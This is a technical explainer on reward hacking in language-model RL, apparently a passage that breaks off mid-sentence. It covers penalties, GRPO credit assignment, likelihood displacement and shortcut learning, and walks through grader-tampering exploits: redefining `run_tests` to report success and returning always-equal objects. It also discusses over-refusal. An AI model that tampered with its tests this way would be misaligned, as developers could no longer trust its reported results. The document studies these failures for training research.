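# When penalizing a reward exploit teaches a model to avoid the wrong thing

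## What the failure is and how to recognize it

In reinforcement learning, a program, a person or another model scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so the model sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task. Developers who catch this can subtract points from the outputs that cheat. But those outputs also have other things in common, such as a topic, a layout, a turn of phrase or a kind of task, and the model may learn to avoid one of those instead of the cheating.

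Suppose a company trains a model to write Python programs. For each problem, a function named `run_tests` runs the model's program on a few inputs and checks the answers. The program runs in the same session as this function, so if it defines its own `run_tests`, that definition replaces the original. At some point in training, the model writes a program whose `run_tests` checks nothing and prints a success message. The program gets full marks, and programs like it become more common. The developers notice, add a detector, and subtract points from every program that redefines the function. The redefinitions stop. After release, a user asks the model for a sorting function with unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether other code works. The model writes the sorting function but no tests. When the user asks again, the model writes a paragraph on how to check the function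 by hand.

The exploit and the penalty in this story closely resemble ones in published work. For instance, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small openly available language model, can overwrite the tests that evaluate it, and compared penalties with other remedies. The user who gets no tests is fictional. Few studies have looked directly for that last step, so the story helps define terms but is not evidence that the failure is common.

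### The parts of a training run

The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For the sorting problem, the policy puts some probability on programs that work, some on programs with bugs, and some on programs that include their own `run_tests`. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. In the sorting problem, a rollout is one program; for a model that opens files and runs commands, it is the whole sequence of actions. The *reward* is the number the rollout receives, such as 1 if `run_tests` reports success and 0 if it reports failure.

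The developers want a correct program, but they reward a report of success. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined this gap in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would value these results at 1 and 2, respectively.

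Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies that choose actions probabilistically, any two reward functions are hackable unless one is constant or they rank all policies alike. This standard is strict because two reward functions count as hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never find that pair. A penalty changes the proxy, but the new proxy is still hackable unless it ranks policies as the developers would.

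An *exploit* is behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what they act on. Rewriting tests is an environment-level exploit, in which the policy alters the tools, logs or tests used to evaluate it. Feature-level exploits, such as padding an answer because the scorer favours long ones, are at the other end of the survey's scale.

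A *penalty* reduces the reward for a rollout in which an exploit has been detected, and the *monitor* is the program, probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) or model that detects it. Some monitors are more reliable than others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying exploits, the model cannot collect the proxy reward for a wrong answer without editing a file, so comparing the files before and after catches every case. The penalty is a fixed amount, and at its largest setting an exploit earns the same reward as a wrong answer. Exploits in other settings leave less obvious traces. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which coding agents can edit the test files or write the expected answers directly into the program. It detects exploits using tests that the agent never sees, a language model judge, and a check for edits to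 the test files. The judge did very well in unambiguous cases. A file check alone would miss an agent that copies in the answers without editing the test files.

The monitor decides which rollouts lose reward. What the loss does to the policy depends on the training method, and the one that matters most here is *GRPO*, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in that work) and compares them with one another. Each rollout gets an *advantage*, which is in general its reward minus some baseline. GRPO takes the group's average as the baseline and divides by the group's standard deviation:

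$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy in the constructed case writes eight programs for one problem. Three are honest and pass, three are honest and fail, and two overwrite `run_tests`. Suppose also that the penalty removes the full point an overwriting program would have earned.

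| Programs | Reward, no penalty | Advantage, no penalty | Reward, with penalty | Advantage, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, pass | 1 | +0.77 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 honest, fail | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 2 overwrite `run_tests` | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces an overwriting program as strongly as a correct one. The penalty reverses this, so training discourages the overwriting program as strongly as it had reinforced it. The penalty also lowers the group average, so correct programs are reinforced more than before and failed ones are discouraged less.

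So far the penalty does what the developers hoped, but it applies to more than the exploit. Training changes the probabilities of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes in, and GRPO in its basic form assigns the rollout's advantage to every token in it. The advantage of −0.77 applies to the line that replaces `run_tests`, and equally to the sorting loop above it, the comments, and any habits of phrasing that go with writing test code. This single negative number doesn't show which part of the response was at fault. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, contrasts learning from human feedback with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Learning from human feedback works at the level of the whole response and includes negative feedback about which kinds of response to avoid.

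### Telling the right lesson from the wrong one

The developers in the constructed case see the redefinitions stop. This would happen whether the model had learned to leave the grader alone or to avoid test code. Test code is the *surface feature* here, meaning that either it or the exploit can occur without the other. To tell which lesson the model learned, the developers have to test all four combinations of the exploit and the surface feature, with each present or absent.

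| Exploit | Test code | Example | After the right lesson | After the wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | A program redefines `run_tests` so that it checks nothing | The model avoids it | The model avoids it |
| Present | Absent | A program returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every check passes | The model avoids it | The model may still write it |
| Absent | Present | A user asks for unit tests, and the program comes with honest ones | The model writes it | The model avoids it |
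| Absent | Absent | A plain sorting function | The model writes it | The model writes it |

Whether the model learned to avoid the exploit or to avoid test code makes no difference for programs that contain both or neither. It matters for programs with honest tests and for programs that disable the grader without any test code. If nearly all the programs seen in training contained both or neither, the training curves look the same whichever lesson the model learned.

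*Surface avoidance* is the failure in which a penalty for an exploit makes the policy avoid a surface feature that accompanied the exploit. In terms of the table, the policy writes honest tests less often than it would have without the penalty, on requests that call for them. The comparison with an unpenalized policy is needed because some models write few tests to begin with. Plain programs serve as a control. If the model has also become worse at writing sorting functions, the penalty has probably done some general damage to its coding, which is a separate problem.

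The remaining combination, a disabled grader without test code, shows whether the model has also learned the right lesson. If the model avoids test code and no longer tampers with the grader in any way, the penalty worked but went too far. If it avoids test code but still cheats by other means, the developers have lost useful test code and still have the original problem. These behaviors are matters of degree because a policy assigns probabilities. For example, a model that used to add tests to nine programs in ten may now add them to four in ten.

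The test works only if one can describe the exploit separately from the feature. This is easy for `run_tests`, because a program either disables the grader or does not. It is much harder for padding, where the exploit is mostly the length of the answer, so a model that becomes terse after a penalty for padding may have learned roughly what its developers meant. Developers must also decide what behavior they want, since the table does not specify it. They may be happy for the model to write no test code in that one training environment, but it is a problem if the model also writes none for a user who asked for tests. Over-refusal is the same kind of failure, with a dangerous request in place of the exploit. The model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

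### Shortcut learning

Machine learning has long had the problem that when two rules fit the same data, a model can learn the wrong one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to use position rather than shape. Tests on pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed this, since both rules give the right answer there. Geirhos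 and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which has a different design, could not have taken this shortcut, so the rule a model learns depends on its design as well as its data.

Position in this experiment corresponds to test code in the constructed case, and shape corresponds to tampering with the grader. The parallel is only partial, because the network had a correct label for every picture, whereas the policy gets a single reward for a long program, and what it writes determines which examples it sees next.

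A documented case from a deployed model is closer to this setting, although it involved a reward rather than a penalty. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which became noticeable with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score outputs containing those words higher than outputs for the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt and rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, where the reward did not apply.

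From these measurements, OpenAI reasonably infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to everything else, though it also points to a second channel, later fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, which included goblins. The case is at most suggestive about surface avoidance. It shows that an incidental feature of scored outputs can spread well beyond the condition in which they were scored, but not that a penalty spreads in the same way. The Nerdy reward also favoured creature words directly, so it is more like a monitor that reacts to test code than an accurate monitor whose penalty happens to hit test code as well.

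### Four routes to the failure

A penalty can end in surface avoidance by at least four routes, and one training run may involve several of them.

- Coarse credit: the training method spreads one score over a whole rollout, so the penalty also lowers the probability of harmless choices that stood beside the exploit.
- An ambiguous lesson: if the penalized programs all contain test code and the others do not, "write no test code" fits the evidence as well as "leave the grader alone", and the model may learn the former.
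- A faulty detector: a monitor that reacts to test code flags honest tests too, and the penalty then falls on the surface feature directly.
- Incentives that make avoidance pay: if a failed or flagged attempt costs points and declining costs none, a policy that seldom succeeds earns more by declining.

The last of these differs from coarse credit and the ambiguous lesson because the model has learned correctly from a badly set reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost. They class this as shortcut learning because the reward function contained the shortcut. Separating a misread penalty from a badly set reward helps when repairing the training run. More varied examples, or a finer assignment of blame within the rollout, could correct a model that has misread a sound penalty. Neither would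 help with the Tetris player, because pausing did earn it more reward. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, avoiding the task has itself become an exploit, because the penalized reward ranks it above an honest attempt and the true reward ranks it below.

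## How a penalty on a whole answer reaches the choices around the exploit

Coarse credit comes from the rule by which training turns a reward into changes in token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, move the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises this sum, scaled by the rollout's advantage. For $G$ rollouts of a prompt $x$, the update is

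$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. The advantage $A_i$ has no index for position, so it multiplies every token's term alike. GRPO also averages over tokens and limits how far one batch can move a probability.

The same multiplier affects uncertain choices more than near-certain ones. Suppose the policy chooses between two continuations and gives the one it picks a probability of $p$. Raising the log-odds of that continuation, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a small amount raises $\ln p$ by $1-p$ times as much. An advantage of −0.75 therefore pushes the log-odds by only −0.0075 if the policy is 99% sure of its choice, and by −0.375 if the choice is even. So a penalty has little effect on a closing bracket but can have a much larger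 one on the decision to write a test function.

### A worked example with sixteen programs

Suppose the policy in the constructed case writes 16 programs for one problem. Four fake their tests and get a reward of −1. The other twelve get 0, since the example leaves out any reward for correctness. The group average is −0.25, so the advantage is −0.75 for the four and +0.25 for the twelve. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which multiplies every number below by 2.3 and changes no comparison.)

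Early in each program, the policy chooses whether to write a test function. We use $s$ for the choice to write one. After $s$, the policy chooses whether to make the function a fake. All four exploiting programs contain $s$, and so do two of the clean ones. If we take these frequencies as the policy's probabilities, the chance of $s$ is 6/16 and the chance of a fake given $s$ is 4/6.

A program with $s$ pushes the log-odds of $s$ by $A(1-p)$, and a program without it pushes them by $-Ap$. Because the advantages add up to zero, the terms with $p$ cancel, which leaves the sum of the advantages of the programs that contain $s$:

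$$4(-0.75) + 2(0.25) = -2.5$$

The decision to fake the tests comes up only in the six programs that have any:

$$4(-0.75)\left(1-\tfrac{4}{6}\right) + 2(0.25)\left(-\tfrac{4}{6}\right) = -1.33$$

The developers meant to discourage fake tests, but this update discourages writing tests at all almost twice as strongly as it discourages faking them. The ratio depends on how many of the clean programs contain honest tests.

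| Clean programs with a test function (of 12) | Push on writing a test function | Push on faking it, once written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −1.33 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 8 | −1.0 | −2.67 |
| 12 | 0 | −3.0 |

Frequent honest use protects a feature, such as test functions, in two ways. The positive advantages of honest tests offset the penalty on $s$, and honest tests give the update something to compare the fakes with. If no clean program has a test function, then every test function in the group is a fake, and the decision to fake gets no push. If eight clean programs have one, most of the push falls on that decision.

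These are the pushes from one update. We can also follow them through training if we treat the two decisions as separately adjustable log-odds and use exact averages. Suppose training continues until the share of programs with an exploit has dropped from 25% to 1%. If we start from two clean programs with tests, the share of programs with honest tests falls from 12.5% to about 2.7%. If we start from eight, it falls only from 50% to about 43%. In the first run, the policy still fakes about 27% of the test functions it writes, and it exploits less mainly because it writes so few. Both pushes fade as the exploit disappears, and nothing brings the honest tests back unless they help to earn reward in some other way.

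### What changes with exact gradients

The push of −2.5 equals 16 × 0.375 × 0.625 × (−0.667). Here 0.375 is the share of programs with a test function, 0.625 is the share without, and −0.667 is the difference in average reward between them. The same relation holds for any two-way choice when the samples are fresh and the averages exact. Writing $J$ for the expected reward, $\ell_s$ for the log-odds of $s$ and $p_s$ for its probability,

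$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell_s} = p_s(1-p_s)\left(\mathbb{E}[r\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid \text{not } s]\right)$$

On average, then, a choice becomes less likely only to the extent that making it raises the chance of a penalty. For example, each exploiting program that names a variable `result` instead of `output` pushes down the probability of that name, but if the name is equally common in clean programs, their upward pushes cancel the downward ones.

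This limits how much one can attribute to coarse credit. In the example, writing a test function raises the chance of a penalty from zero to two thirds, so the update against $s$ is correct for the current policy. The developers would prefer that the policy keep writing tests and change what it does next, but the reward doesn't encode that preference. Scoring each step separately wouldn't solve the problem either. In the step-by-step version of GRPO that Lambert describes, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow it. A penalty placed exactly on the exploit would therefore not affect the code after it, but it would still affect the test function's opening line.

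Even with an accurate monitor, the penalty's effect on innocent choices cancels out only if the averages are exact, the rollouts come from the current policy, and training can change one choice without changing others. Real training runs violate all three conditions to some degree. Inaccurate monitors have also reduced models' coding performance.

Small batches make the averages inexact. If half of all programs use the name `result`, it should appear in about two of the four exploiting programs and six of the twelve clean ones, for a total push of zero. If chance puts it in three of the four exploiting programs instead, the push is −0.75. These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.87 per group in the example, but no consistent direction, so they tend to average out over many groups while the push on $s$ accumulates. They can still be large when the exploit is rare. With the usual division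 by the standard deviation, a lone exploiting program among 16 gets an advantage of −3.87, which applies to every accidental feature of that program.

Some methods sample only one rollout per prompt, so they can't compare it with other answers to the same prompt. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes one such method and notes that it lacks the partial cancellation that GRPO gets on tokens shared by good and bad rollouts. Its optional remedy is to penalize only the tokens in a failed rollout where the policy was most uncertain. This would exempt routine code but still penalize tokens where the model makes an open decision, such as whether to write tests.

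How stale rollouts become depends on how often the policy generates new ones. In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 256 maths problems and spread them over 32 updates, so the last update used answers from a policy 31 updates old. If a policy has stopped faking tests by then, test functions and fakes still appear together in its old rollouts. GRPO's clipping limits the damage. In the paper's setup, once a penalized token's probability has fallen by 20% since sampling, the rollout containing that token stops pushing it down.

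Shared weights are harder to deal with, because more samples don't remove their effect. A model has no separate dial for each choice. If one update on a rollout $y$ has step size $\eta$ and advantage $A$, the log-probability of any other output $z$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ln \pi(z) \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \ln\pi(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ln\pi(y)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, penalizing $y$ also lowers the probability of $z$. For example, penalizing a fake test suite could make the model less likely to write an honest one for a user, because it uses much of the same computation to write both.

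### Fixed datasets and likelihood displacement

Offline preference training is the extreme case of stale data, because its training pairs usually stay fixed. The common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. In one such pair, the rejected answer might fake its tests while the preferred answer has none. In on-policy training, where the policy keeps producing new rollouts, a policy that stopped faking would soon produce honest tests, and the push against test functions would fade. With DPO, the fixed pair supplies no honest tests to counter that push. The push does weaken as the gap widens, but making all test code less likely widens the gap just as well as making fake tests less likely.

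DPO can also widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less probable. Researchers noticed this weakness before they saw anything similar in GRPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. To look for its cause in the simplest case they could construct, they gave a model one statement to agree or disagree with and used DPO to train it to prefer one single-word answer over another. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they tried. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

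They explain this geometrically. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next token by how well that vector aligns with the token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". If the two words have similar vectors, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including whatever made them both negative answers. The remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

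For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. Write $H^+$ for the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and $H^-$ for the sum over the rejected one. The score, which they call CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the two answers are more alike to the model. The researchers took groups of 512 pairs from a standard preference dataset at five levels of this score and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict how much probability they lost.

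The experiment closest to surface avoidance concerned refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model they were about to train. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to choose between answers of the same kind. The models already refused often, so for over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, and DPO penalized one for being slightly worse than the other. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

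This result complicates the lesson of the 16 programs, where honest use of the feature protected it from the penalty. Here, refusing declined even though the preferred answers also contained many refusals. The model generated the samples itself, but they were fixed once training began, and the same weights produced both the rejected and the preferred refusals. The result shows that a penalty can reduce a behaviour that the preferred examples also contain, although it is not a case of surface avoidance, since nobody was penalizing an exploit.

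Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the decline and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred answers also prevented the decline, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering has the drawback of discarding most of the data.

Later work has mostly refined this account. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition in terms of gradients. To first order, the preferred answer $y_w$ loses probability to the update against the rejected answer $y_l$ when

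$$\nabla\ln\pi(y_w)\cdot\nabla\ln\pi(y_l) > \lVert\nabla\ln\pi(y_w)\rVert^2$$

so that the overlap between the two answers outweighs the preferred answer's own push upwards. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observed the spread directly. One training step on a single pair also raised the probability of a lightly reworded copy of the preferred answer, while unrelated answers hardly moved. That is the helpful side of the same coupling, because a model that could not generalize from an answer to its paraphrase would learn very little.

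Researchers agree less on where in an answer probability is lost and how to prevent it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and reports that a regularizing term kept the preferred answers' probability roughly level under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the training objective instead. In a short literature review, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups blame pairs of similar answers but measure similarity differently. It also notes that DPO has tended to lower performance in maths and reasoning, where few answers are correct, so lost probability is more likely to go to a wrong one.

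### Penalizing wrong answers in GRPO

Fresh samples do not necessarily solve the problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this on maths questions with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers per question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question they started from the same weights, made one GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. The likelihood of many correct answers barely rose, and for some it fell. They call both outcomes *lazy likelihood displacement*.

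To find the cause, they repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero. The correct answers now gained much more, in many cases several times as much, so the penalty on wrong answers had been limiting the gains of correct ones. In the problems with the smallest gains, they found wrong answers that were nearly right, and in one case an answer that was right but in the wrong format. GRPO had penalized all the sound reasoning in these answers along with the mistake.

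Removing the penalty altogether is not the answer. On some problems the correct answers gained less without it, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fully trained without negative advantages, averaged 39.84% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 41.14% for ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on selected tokens. For each token $k'$ in a wrong answer, they estimate how much penalizing it would hurt the correct answers in the same group:

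$$c_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},\, h_{k'}\rangle$$

The sums run over every token $k$ of every correct answer $i$. The vectors $h$ are the model's internal representations of the text before each token, and $\alpha$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A token scores high if the model was in a similar state and made a similar choice somewhere in a correct answer. The method, called NTHR, weakens the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold.

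One example asks how many numbers below 30 are both odd and prime. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29. The high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the solution. In the single-update test, sparing the high-scoring tokens from the penalty improved the correct answers' gains on all three models. Sparing the same number of random tokens helped only modestly, which is good evidence that the score finds tokens that matter to correct answers.

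The effect on final accuracy is smaller and less certain.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

These percentages are averages over five benchmarks, and the average always rises. But two of the benchmarks are so small that one problem can move a score by about three points. Most of the 0.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes from a single extra problem on AIME 2024, a competition exam. The 3B model's gain comes largely from AMC, another competition set, while its scores on two of the larger benchmarks fell. The likelihood measurements are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the accuracy scores.

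In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng and colleagues extended the score to tokens in correct answers. A few tokens had a large influence on the probability of correct answers, and most had almost none. Training on the influential tokens alone worked about as well as training on every token. Both right and wrong answers contained tokens that raised the probability of correct answers and tokens that lowered it. So when every token in a long program gets the same advantage, most of the effect probably comes from a few positions, and whether a surface feature becomes less likely depends on whether it occupies one of them.

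These experiments penalized mistaken attempts at the task, not exploits, and measured the loss to correct answers to the same problem. Using them to explain why a user might receive no unit tests requires assuming that the loss also spreads from one prompt to another. The shared-weights argument gives a reason to expect that, but Deng and colleagues did not measure it.

NTHR protects a token because correct answers in the same group resemble it, so it is unlikely to protect the test function in an exploiting program if no clean program in the group has one. In the worked example, this is also the case where the whole push falls on $s$.

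### When the model takes several steps

The problem is worse for agents because they can take many good steps before failing. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) compared wrong answers about long documents with the correct chains of reasoning for the same questions. The wrong answers often contained much of the correct chain, and more of it on easier questions. The paper infers that penalizing a whole wrong answer risks suppressing the valid reasoning in it.

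In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (December 2025), Deng, Li and colleagues followed what happens to such steps during training. Their models answered factual questions by writing search queries and reading the results, and got a reward only for the final answer. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probability of correct rollouts first stagnated, then declined slowly from about training step 60 to 120 while the reward was still rising, and then fell sharply. In single-update tests from training steps 120 to 140, the probability of correct rollouts dropped for more than half of the questions.

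The penalty on wrong rollouts often fell on correct searches. Deng and colleagues counted the opening search in a wrong rollout as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout's search. By step 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts began with a correct search. The probability of that opening action also fell faster than that of the next action, and eventually the model began to write meaningless tokens. Under exact gradients, a correct search should not lose probability this way, since it does not make a wrong answer more likely. Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to the similarity between right and wrong rollouts and to the low probability of the wrong ones, which makes their gradients larger. The effect reinforces itself as correct rollouts also become less probable.

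Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models they trained. Their fix, LLDS, keeps the penalty and adds a loss term that applies whenever an action in a rollout with zero or positive advantage becomes less probable. The term affects only the tokens responsible for the drop. At sufficient strength, it prevented the collapse in all four models, while a setting twenty times weaker delayed it by only about 20 steps. This supports their diagnosis, though a term that resists falling probabilities might stabilize training whatever caused the collapse.

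Average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.350 to 0.480 for the 7B base model, a relative gain of 37.1%. For the 3B base model, Deng and colleagues report a gain of 45.2%, but the averages in their table, 0.312 and 0.440, give 41%. LLDS alone raised the 3B model to 0.360. The rest of the gain came from a variant that protects the final answer less and so encourages the model to search more often. The baseline was ordinary GRPO at its best point before collapsing, so the comparison is fair to GRPO.

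For a coding agent trained with a penalty on exploits, the equivalent of the opening search would be reading the test file or running the existing tests. An honest agent needs to do both, and so does an agent about to tamper with the tests. LLDS could protect these steps only if enough unpenalized rollouts contained them.

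## Why a model can learn the surface feature instead of the exploit

Better credit assignment would solve only part of the problem. Even if training penalized exactly the right tokens, the model would still have to generalize from the penalized rollouts to new ones, and more than one rule may fit the rollouts it has seen.

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 rollouts and an accurate monitor penalizes 100 of them. Test code appears in 95 of the penalized rollouts and in 5 of the other 900.

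| | Penalized | Not penalized |
|---|---|---|
| With test code | 95 | 5 |
| Without test code | 5 | 895 |

The rule "avoid the exploit" fits all 1,000 programs. The rule "avoid test code" is wrong on 10 of them, or 1%, because it misses five exploits and rejects five honest programs. A policy that stopped writing test code would cut its penalty rate from 10% to 5 in 900, or 0.56%. If 30% of honest work after training calls for test code, the same rule would wrongly avoid all of that work, up from 0.56% of honest work during training.

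Only ten rollouts distinguish the two rules. If they are randomly distributed across groups of 16, about 85% of groups contain none of them. The number of honest tests also depends on what the policy learns. It will write more of them if it learns to stop faking tests, but even the original five will disappear if it learns to stop writing tests. When the feature is a visible sign of the exploit, penalizing the feature can remove it without removing the exploit.

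### What favours one rule over another

When the data barely distinguish two rules, which one a model learns depends partly on how easily it can represent each feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied this with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could classify the pictures by either half. To find out which half it used, they shuffled one half across the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. The network had learned to use the digits, which are easier to tell apart, and ignored the vehicles.

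The networks also relied on the simple feature when it was less reliable than the complex ones. In one artificial dataset, it could give the right answer at most 95% of the time, while each of the more complex features could give it every time. In the 1,000 rollouts, "avoid test code" is right 99% of the time. A model can recognize test code from a few tokens, but to recognize a fake test, it has to work out whether the test checks anything.

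*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these two properties *predictivity*, how well a feature predicts the answer, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Its theory and experiments indicate that availability can outweigh predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the correct label rose. If that holds for penalties, a closer match between test code and the exploit would both reduce the wrong rule's errors and make the rule easier to learn.

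All of this evidence comes from classifiers. A large language model starts training with many more concepts, and "this program cheats its grader" may already be one of them, so the feature that is simpler for a small image network may not be simpler for a language model.

It also matters which feature the model learns early. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss learns most from examples it gets wrong or is unsure about. With two classes, the size of the push from one example is

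$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is the classifier's score in favour of the correct answer. At $m=0$ the push is 0.5. If an easy feature has already raised $m$ to 4, the push is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. Any harder feature has to be learned from what remains. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect in a simplified model of wide networks with two coupled features. It proves that making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

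The paper also shows the effect with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network ignored the vertical axis almost entirely. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not bring back the curved boundary, but penalizing large output scores did, because it stops the easy feature from using up the training signal.

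Something similar could happen with a penalty. At the start of the example, about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one penalized rollout. Once the policy stops writing test code, only about 8.5% do, so the model gets far less information about the remaining exploits. GRPO partly offsets this because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the rare penalties. Applying gradient starvation to penalties is an extrapolation from classification, since the gradient starvation experiments did not involve reinforcement learning.

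How often a feature occurs also matters. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term gradient starvation, showed that a feature present throughout a class slows the learning of one present in only some of its examples. But a pattern that is rare in the whole dataset can still cause harm. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, an open language model, to its published training data. About 250 examples, less than 0.03% of a dataset of about 940,000, taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as a question asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

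Murray and colleagues then trained models with different numbers of these examples, and with added questions in the same form whose premises were true. Using fewer false premises or more true ones made the models less likely to reject true facts, and they still rejected false ones over 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the data caused the mistake, and that a few counterexamples of the right kind can correct it. The training was supervised, though, so the models learned from example answers rather than penalties. Murray and colleagues have only preliminary evidence on whether later reinforcement learning removes such habits, and it suggests that the habits weaken in some cases and strengthen in others.

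### What the model already associates with the feature

A language model also comes to the penalty with existing habits. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a weighted mix of ready-made policies and assume that training changes only the weights. Write $w_i$ for the weight of policy $i$, $r_i$ for its average reward on the training tasks and $\bar r$ for the average reward of the whole mix. Each weight depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$, which training changes at the rate

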